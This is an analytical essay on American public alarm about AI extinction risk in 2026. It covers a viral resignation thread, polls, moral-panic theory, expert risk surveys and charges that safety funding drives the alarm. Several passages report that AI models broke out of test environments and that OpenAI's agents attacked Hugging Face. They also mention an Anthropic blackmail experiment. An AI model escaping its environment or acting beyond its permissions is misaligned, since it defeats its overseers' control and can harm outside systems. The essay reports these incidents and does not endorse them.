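The finding is hard to weigh without those numbers, because it means only that salience rose more in the week than over the previous year. If it had risen by half a point over the year, a jump of one point would qualify, and so would a jump of twenty. The level of salience after the jump is more informative. Hashim and colleagues took from another of Shor's posts that AI then ranked 22nd among the issues voters considered important, roughly tied with crime. The week may well have been extraordinary for AI and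 still have left it far down most voters' lists.

Concern was much higher than salience, as it had been in the spring. In a Politico poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". This does not show that fear had doubled since Jain's June survey, in which 27% of voters called extinction likely, because many people would call a 10% risk moderate but not likely. Another poll from that week found that 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, so most people did not accept the theory that the warnings were marketing.

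### Why this warning and not an earlier one?

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. His post had about a million views after two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was far more senior. X may have changed how it distributes posts since 2024, but that poorly explains the gap between Coxon's views and those of Sharma, who posted only seven months earlier.

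Coxon's financial sacrifice can't explain the attention his thread drew on the first night, because the thread doesn't mention it. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he gave up stock options two months before they would have vested, which counts against the idea that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. But he spoke of the options only afterwards, to Axios. Others had risked more with less effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his vested equity. Coxon's standing as an insider was also open to attack. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked how he could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", although Coxon had also spent years at OpenAI.

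The timing better supports confirmation by colleagues as an explanation. Hubinger's reply came early enough to affect most of the views, and Axios judged that it made the warning vastly more explosive. paddo considered it the main cause and endorsed a description of the episode as a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief private state it once they see others doing so. But insiders had confirmed the danger before. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. More insiders backed that letter than backed Coxon, and it came after the AI agents' escape, but the public reaction was much smaller.

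The letter and the thread differed most in their drama. The letter asked for support for policy tools. In the thread, a young man who had quit his job said that his former colleagues thought everyone might die, and one of them agreed and gave a number. Dramatisation is on Kasperson's list of features, so the framework can accommodate this difference, but nobody used it in advance to predict that the letter would fail and the thread would succeed.

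The incidents with AI agents probably explain more of the difference between February and September. In 2023 a sceptic could say that no AI system had done anything like what the signatories feared. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. The Hugging Face attack, which Coxon cited, had high signal value in Slovic's sense because it did limited damage but suggested that the makers were not in control. Fear was already building before the thread. On 26 August, *The AI Reckoning Is Upon Us* (Sykes, 2026) discussed "yet another apocalyptic warning", this one from Bill Gates. But other things had also changed since February, including growing anger about data centres and jobs.

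Another possible explanation is the safety movement's turn to social-media creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by the spring, an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley was supporting experienced creators on condition that 60% of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 content projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. One YouTuber turned an unpopular video about an Anthropic experiment into one with 10 million views by changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder". Some people may have learned the argument from this campaign before Coxon made it, but there is little sign that the campaign prepared the public as a whole. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society was no higher in the spring of 2026 than in June 2025, and accounts of the first night don't give paid creators an important role.

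Luck belongs on the list too. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unknown songs. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers split these people into eight separate groups. The same song could do very well in one group and poorly in another. Very good songs seldom failed completely and very bad ones seldom won, but most of the ranking was unpredictable. If posts on X behave similarly, the incidents and the early confirmation made a very large reaction possible, but there may be no single factor that explains the 173 million views.

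### Do messages about extinction mobilise people?

Ten months before the thread, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that warnings like Coxon's don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, most of them marketers and policy researchers who want AI regulated, gave three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid self-improvement by AI hard to picture. They also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The paper suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

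The historical evidence came from search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

The experimental evidence comes from an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions showed a respondent four messages and asked for the most and least compelling, so each respondent saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

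The design limits what we can conclude from that. Forced choices rank messages against one another but don't measure whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition, and a message that comes last can still persuade. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One oddly worded sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and unlucky wording could have done the same to existential risk. The test also didn't include anything like a named researcher resigning from a famous company.

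In September 2026, millions of people engaged with a message about extinction, so the paper's strongest claim, that most of the public would actively dismiss such messages, looks too confident. The evidence is more favourable to the central claim by Trippenbach and colleagues, which was about mobilisation. They had allowed that a bold message would catch attention at first. They had also argued that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and the Hugging Face attack supplied the example that earlier warnings about extinction had lacked.

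Political advertising is a better test of what mobilises voters than views on X, because campaigns pay for what they think will work. Candidates used the issue before the November midterm elections. In *Was this the AI election?* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that the Democrats' congressional campaign committee referred to AI and data centres in its published messaging for almost half of the key contested races, focusing particularly on tax breaks for data-centre developers. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but on the whole, campaign professionals seem to have agreed with Trippenbach and colleagues about which message to lead with.

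### How quickly did attention fade?

Attention to the thread itself collapsed within days. Of the 173 million views it had by 25 September, at least 150 million (87%) came in the first two days, or 75 million a day. Between 13 and 25 September it gained about four million, or a third of a million a day.

The subject held attention longer than the post did because new events kept renewing it. Amodei's essay appeared on the fourth day, when the first burst of attention was almost over, and Trump's replies followed a few days later. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September. On 8 October an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from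 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, so the range can't be read as a trend. Critics were still using Coxon's name in October, when the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, described extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself had imposed.

By the end of October, few Americans considered AI the most important issue. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people name any issue, less than 0.5% said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Neither result proves that AI had become a lower priority since September, because Blue Rose ranked issues differently and an election draws attention to other subjects. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI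 still ranked above crime and gun policy in the contested states.

By late November, AI news had turned to other subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction from AI, opened his weekly digest, *AI #196* (2026), with a fall in the stock market, the return of Nvidia's chief executive and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In the same issue, he recommended an interview with Christiano, who had written in the week of Coxon's resignation that most people could die if companies built a superintelligence without better alignment.

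## Is alarm about AI a moral panic?

Alarm about AI has some features of a moral panic. Many people are worried, and a few have attacked buildings. But a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the threat, and it is hard to show that alarm about AI is disproportionate when well-informed people's estimates of the chance of disaster range from well under 1% to 80%.

### Folk devils and a checklist

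The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He had studied how newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in English seaside towns in the 1960s. In his account, people come to see a group or event as a threat to society's values, and journalists exaggerate and stereotype it. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities act. Then the fear fades or disappears from view, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils". People who campaign to have something treated as a threat are called "moral entrepreneurs".

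Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, contrasts this British version with an American one, which Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda published in 1994. Cohen described a sequence of events, while Goode and Ben-Yehuda drew up a list of criteria. Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, calls their book the standard text. The criteria are:

- **Concern.** Some event or conduct makes people anxious.
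- **Hostility.** People treat those they hold responsible as folk devils.
- **Consensus.** The negative reaction is broad and unified.
- **Disproportionality.** People exaggerate the threat.
- **Volatility.** The panic appears and disappears suddenly.

Calling something a moral panic does not mean that nothing happened, as Cohen later stressed, but the threat does have to be a moral one. A reference article from EBSCO excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001 because, although they caused great anxiety, they did not threaten a specific social value. Fear of extinction looks more like that anxiety than like fear of drugs or delinquents, since somebody who thinks an AI system may kill their children is not defending a moral code. The alarm becomes moral when people condemn the developers, as Coxon did when he accused them of gambling with other people's lives.

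### Why each technology panic starts again

Moral panic theory explains how people come to fear a new technology, but not why much the same fears return with the next one. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers an explanation. One of its examples is a 1941 study of several hundred children by the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Few parents worry about radio now, but researchers have since made very similar claims about smartphones and social media.

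Orben's cycle has four stages. In the first, a society becomes worried about a technology, partly because people assume that technology changes everyone's life in the same way and that nobody can steer it. In the second, politicians take up the worry, which can benefit them, and leave scientists to find the answer. In the third, scientists treat the technology as entirely new because they have no general theory that would let them use what earlier researchers learned about radio or television. In the fourth, their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by the time they arrive another technology has caught the public's attention.

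A panic in Orben's sense does bring in research money, but she argues that researchers spend much of it inefficiently. If AI safety research followed the same pattern, alarm could enlarge the field without making anyone safer. The pattern seems to fit studies of chatbots and children better than research on losing control of AI, because every wave of alarm since 2014 has concerned the same technology and some researchers have worked on it throughout. They can build on earlier results, at least where methods developed for older systems still work on new ones.

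*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some worries about AI may fade, as earlier worries did in the "privacy panic cycles" over early portable cameras and, later, drones and wearable devices. They may, but a list of past panics is a biased sample because it leaves out warnings that turned out to be right, such as the early ones about asbestos and leaded petrol.

### Four of the five criteria

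AI meets the criterion of concern. In June 2025, 43% of American adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, although very few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

The evidence of hostility is more mixed. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. But protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, so many of these people may be angry about something other than extinction. The targets are also unusual, because AI companies are among the richest in the world, whereas the mods and rockers were young people with little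 power to answer back.

There is no consensus about extinction, which only 27% of voters in Jain's survey thought likely, but Americans come much closer to agreeing that AI is developing too fast. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) argues that, on balance, social media make panics more likely, although the variety of modern media could also prevent a unified reaction by letting doubters reply at once. Social media spread both Coxon's warning and the attacks on it in September 2026.

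Concern about AI has been too durable for a classic panic, although single episodes are volatile, as the rapid decline in views of Coxon's thread shows. According to a guide from the University of Wisconsin-Parkside Library, a panic often vanishes when another takes its place. Concern about extinction fell in 2024 but then recovered without any change of subject, and the belief that AI will harm society held steady from mid-2025 to the spring of 2026.

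### Weiss-Blatt's case

Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the strongest case that the alarm is a panic. The moral entrepreneurs in her account, whom she calls "panic agents", include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the heads of several safety organisations. One of them, Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture, said he did not expect humanity to survive the century. He was later invited to the House of Lords, where he proposed a global "kill switch" for AI. Politicians in several places then wrote strict bills and, in her telling, came to regret them.

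She also blames journalists. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she reports that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion article on best cases. In an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% concerned positive uses. These figures show that frightening stories attract readers, but not that extinction dominated the news. The other 87% of headlines could have been about cheating or copyright, and in the much larger study by Allaham and colleagues, slightly under 3% of articles on AI mentioned existential risk.

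Her best evidence of disproportion concerns proposed laws. Several groups wanted to restrict models by the number of computing operations used to train them. She recounts in Techdirt that the Center for AI Safety at one point proposed banning openly released models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, exceeded that limit, and no disaster followed. Other groups proposed limits of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. She quotes a venture capitalist who joked that the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". She has also accused the campaigners of switching from "human extinction" to "national security" once the political mood changed.

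Llama 2 is a good argument against that particular ban, but a weaker one against the fear behind it. If each new generation of models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of three generations passing safely would still be 0.95³, or about 86%, so a few harmless releases aren't enough to distinguish a 5% risk from no risk. The people she quotes were also mostly worried about systems far more capable than Llama 2.

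### An inverted panic

Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher LaCroix also call the alarm a moral panic, but they blame the AI companies. In their view, the panic inverts Cohen's model. Its chief moral entrepreneurs are the executives, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its folk devil is an imaginary, vastly more capable version of the companies' own products, rather than a group of people.

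Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies benefit in several ways. A product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and therefore valuable. Debate about a future takeover draws attention away from pollution, labour conditions and the use of other people's data. Expensive safety rules may also keep out smaller competitors. The word "AI" helps because it is vague enough to cover climate models, chatbots and hypothetical superintelligence. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a single threat therefore reinforce the image that the companies promote.

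They apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, and that ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law would have been a better place to start. That is a fair criticism of how people described the incident, whether or not the agents' behaviour was a sign of worse to come.

The inversion is less new than it sounds, since Goode and Ben-Yehuda already recognised "elite-engineered" panics, in which powerful people stir up fear to distract the public from other problems. It is also doubtful that company leaders are the main source of the alarm. Yudkowsky wants their laboratories shut, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before his best-known warnings. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI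 or Anthropic existed. Weiss-Blatt's account is also hard to reconcile with this one, since her panic agents are mostly outsiders trying to restrain the companies.

Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, but they do not estimate the harm that future systems might do. They call that harm speculative and treat that as enough to show the outrage is excessive. They also regard much of the anger about data centres as justified, so by their definition that anger is not a moral panic.

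### How large is the risk?

Researchers have been able to check many earlier panics against evidence. Goode later defended the concept of moral panic by citing the American scare over LSD, which he said involved "sensational anecdotes, and bogus claims". Researchers can test claims about what a drug does to the body. Garland quotes a 1978 definition by Stuart Hall and colleagues, under which media coverage signals a panic when it goes beyond what "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain". There is no agreed appraisal of the risk of extinction by AI to compare coverage with.

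Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They concluded that these scenarios can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. Their sample left out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the argument takes place. If they are right, nobody should be confident in a forecast of doom or claim to have shown that the fear is exaggerated.

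Without measurements, both sides turn to surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, leads the best-known series. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences answered her latest survey, run in 2024. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

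The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the result does not mean that half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of everyone dying. The survey has three versions of the question, and each respondent gets one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results for 2023. A chance of at least 10% was given by 47% of those asked about future AI advances in general, 51% of those asked about a failure to control advanced AI, and 41% of those asked about the next 100 years. Since one version had already passed half in 2023, and Alexander doesn't say which version produced "over half" in 2024, the 2024 figure may not be an increase.

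Their paper alternates between "at least" and "greater than" 10%, which could matter a great deal when people answer in round numbers. The medians rule out "greater than", because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median for that question would also be above 10%, and no median was.

Other surveys asked about different outcomes. Most of the figures below come from Grace and colleagues' comparison. The last row is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts gave estimates over three rounds.

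| Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10% |
| 88 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 327 language-technology researchers, 2022 | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
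| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030, for each of 24 risks, under business as usual | Above 10% for 18 risks |

The last result sounds the most alarming, but its definition of catastrophe includes financial losses of more than $100 billion, and a single very bad hurricane can cost that much.

### Can such surveys be trusted?

AI Impacts reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded in 2023, a rate of 15%. Alexander's summary gives 1,580 responses for 2024 but no response rate. The 2024 rate was below 15% unless the invitations reached fewer than about 10,500 people.

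A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the possibility that they were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues. In that case, if 40% of respondents were worried, the share among everyone invited would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. Even after this large correction, worried researchers would be too large a share of the field to call a fringe.

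Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is her best point, because such people have little reason to fill in a survey to promote the subject. But it is also a reason to doubt the number, since a guess from someone who has hardly thought about a question is weak evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

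The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Estimates of risk can also fall as AI improves. The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Alexander guesses that the 2024 figures would be higher today, which the incidents of 2026 make plausible but don't confirm.

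Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this with a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% fell into a separate category for alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%. The response rate was even lower than Grace's, with 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 people invited, or about 4%.

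O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It doesn't contradict Grace's result, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry most about fraud this year. Grace's respondents held similarly mixed views in 2023. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

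These surveys can't establish the size of the risk, but they make it hard to argue that the alarm is disproportionate. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, applied to eight billion people, implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Anyone who calls the alarm disproportionate has to believe that the chance is far smaller, or that such guesses should not guide policy at all. Bareis and colleagues come close to the second position. That position is reasonable, but it is about how to treat uncertainty and doesn't show that the public has overreacted.

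### Is the backlash a panic?

The backlash meets the criterion of hostility better than the alarm does, because it targets a small, identifiable subculture with unusual beliefs. Weiss-Blatt quotes Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who wrote of "AI doomerism" that "Like all cults, it's recruiting". She has herself compared the movement to a doomsday cult and called its work an "influence operation". After the murder of an American health-insurance executive in December 2024, she warned that it could take only one "brainwashed individual" to commit a similar crime.

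The attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026 gives that fear some basis, if people in the industry were right about the motive. But Weiss-Blatt's article also mentions that the protest groups PauseAI and StopAI forbid even jokes about violence. The word "cult" is close to the stereotyping Cohen described, because it covers hundreds of organisations and thousands of researchers, many of whom do ordinary technical work.

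In other respects the backlash doesn't fit the model of a moral panic well. Cohen's folk devils had few powerful allies, while AI safety groups have billionaire donors and have advised governments. The backlash also lacks a consensus. Even in September 2026, when President Trump was calling the fears a hoax, most American voters believed the AI executives' warnings.

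## Who drives the backlash, and are its charges true?

The backlash against AI safety comes from people who agree on little else. Some think AI is already doing serious harm and want stricter rules for it, while others want hardly any rules. So some of their charges conflict, such as the claims that AI safety is a plot to cripple AI companies by law and that it is a plot to enrich them.

### Who is pushing back?

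Researchers and campaigners who prioritize present harms, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and faked images, were among the most prominent opponents in 2023. Many work at universities and non-profits. That June the journal *Nature* took their side in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

Open-source developers have a more practical worry. They release models that anyone can download and modify, and they can't recall a model after releasing it. A law that held them responsible for every later use, or banned releasing models above a certain size, could stop them from working this way.

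Investors mostly object to the cost and delay that rules would bring. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested heavily in AI, pays for some of the political advocacy against regulation, according to Johnston. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. Nvidia would sell fewer processors if AI companies slowed down.

The Trump administration's main argument is that the safety movement's policies would make the United States lose its lead in AI to China, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The philosophy in the title is effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and its donors later became the main funders of AI safety research. Effective altruism's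 reputation suffered badly when one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was exposed as a fraud.

### From the "Doomer Industrial Complex" to the "hoax"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He said wealthy effective altruists had paid a network of groups, which he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", to frighten the public. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research into the groups' funding.

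Sacks returned to the theme after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the uproar was a "psyop", a military term for psychological manipulation, and linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

President Trump adopted the idea on 14 September, posting that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was answering calls for more government oversight from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The same day, he phoned Huang during an interview at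 the *All-In* podcast's conference and told the audience by speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Trump gave no evidence that the danger was invented. He added it to a list of supposed hoaxes that already included climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. He also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes little sense if AI can't do anything very bad. His posts matter mainly as a party cue, a signal from a party's leader that supporters use to decide what to think.

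### Is the alarm a paid campaign?

Part of this charge is true. Safety groups pay online creators to cover the subject. They also give to candidates, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*, three weeks before the midterm elections. But to show that the alarm is fake, critics need evidence that the money produced it or that the people giving the warnings don't believe them.

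The researcher Parker Thayer made the most specific charge. Within two days of Coxon's thread, he called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, sets out Thayer's evidence. People already worried about extinction shared the thread in its first minutes, which strongly affect how widely X distributes a post. Thayer linked these people to funding networks that include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who supply much of that money, are also investors in Anthropic. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for action around the time a radical AI bill was released.

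The shared funding is real, but it doesn't show that anyone gave orders. People who have feared extinction for years would share such a post without being asked. Thayer also thinks the donors want Congress to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would be a strange goal for investors in Anthropic, who would lose a fortune. Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI.

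Stronger evidence of organisation appeared on 24 September, when the technology site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many well-known safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside group. One unnamed source added that the firm had booked Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, for interviews timed to overlap with the announcement. If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was untrue and other people had prepared for the publicity.

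That still wouldn't make Coxon's fear insincere. The AI developer Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to the effective-altruism movement before he joined either company and had chosen his timing with help from experienced media strategists. Goertzel was scathing about the episode, but he too thought Coxon's belief in the danger "seems heartfelt".

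The sums critics quote have grown quickly. Sacks's claim rested on Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had given more than $1 billion. Her October 2026 funding map puts the total at $2.879 billion. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

Weiss-Blatt's total is large, but it doesn't show how much was spent on persuasion. The version of her map that Roytburg describes lists hundreds of separate bodies, including university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. Grants to these bodies cover the salaries of people who test models for dangerous behaviour as well as the cost of YouTube advertisements. The map also covers only the safety movement and leaves out what companies and investors spend against regulation, so it can't show which side spends more to promote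 its views.

The Bull Moose figure is much less useful. By the group's count, $611 million went to candidates, political groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations. If that money is part of the $5.9 billion, it makes up about a tenth of it. Coefficient also funds global health and farm-animal welfare, which could account for much of the rest. The blog Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the *New York Post*'s story about the figures deceptive. The *Post* also quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group with industry backers, who accused the movement of "zero regard for the consequences".

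Advertising by safety groups was probably not the main cause of Americans' growing worry about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose sharply between late 2024 and June 2025, mostly before safety groups began buying mass publicity, and levelled off after they had started. This timing is more informative than the polling Sacks pointed to, in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show the effect of donations.

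People's fears also fit the theory badly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt replies that the movement is still "top down", whatever the public thinks. That may fairly describe how the organisations get their money, but it doesn't explain why the public distrusts AI for different reasons.

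The donors' shares in AI companies do create a conflict of interest, though it may be the opposite of the one Thayer describes. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of such funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Researchers whose future budgets rise with those companies' value have a reason to be lenient with them.

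### Is it marketing or regulatory capture?

In this version, as in Luccioni and LaCroix's inverted panic, the companies themselves are behind the alarm. Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $50 million for each new model. One set of tests would use 0.5% of a large company's $10 billion revenue, but all of a start-up's $50 million revenue, so the large company might welcome the law. A week after Coxon's resignation, Ahmed (2026) argued in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* that AI firms were using unproven warnings of extinction to restrict smaller rivals in this way.

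Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about hypothetical future harm, so that present harm looks small and only they seem able to control the technology.

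Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. Official documents on AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause in training, but none of them paused. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement on extinction. In the same speech she praised American companies' voluntary rules, and Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the Act.

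Officials would probably have behaved much the same way if they had found the warnings convincing. Kayser-Bril offers no document or witness to show that executives planned the shift, and he thinks a secret meeting is unlikely. He suggests that they noticed how powerful the story was and used it. That is plausible, but companies can also take advantage of a danger that is real.

Alexander replies that all versions of the corporate plot are "clearly false". He points out that experts without a stake in the big companies are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, given for work on deep learning, now spend much of their time warning about AI. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after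 AI reaches human level.

Alexander has more evidence that Amodei was worried before he had a company to promote. On a podcast in 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

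This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger in 2023 to sell products, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture. Someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone may also trust only their own company with it, and may support rules that happen to suit that company. To test for capture, critics would have to work out who would bear the costs of a particular bill. Ahmed's worry about small rivals applies more to an expensive licence that every developer needs than to a limit on the largest training runs, which only the richest companies can afford.

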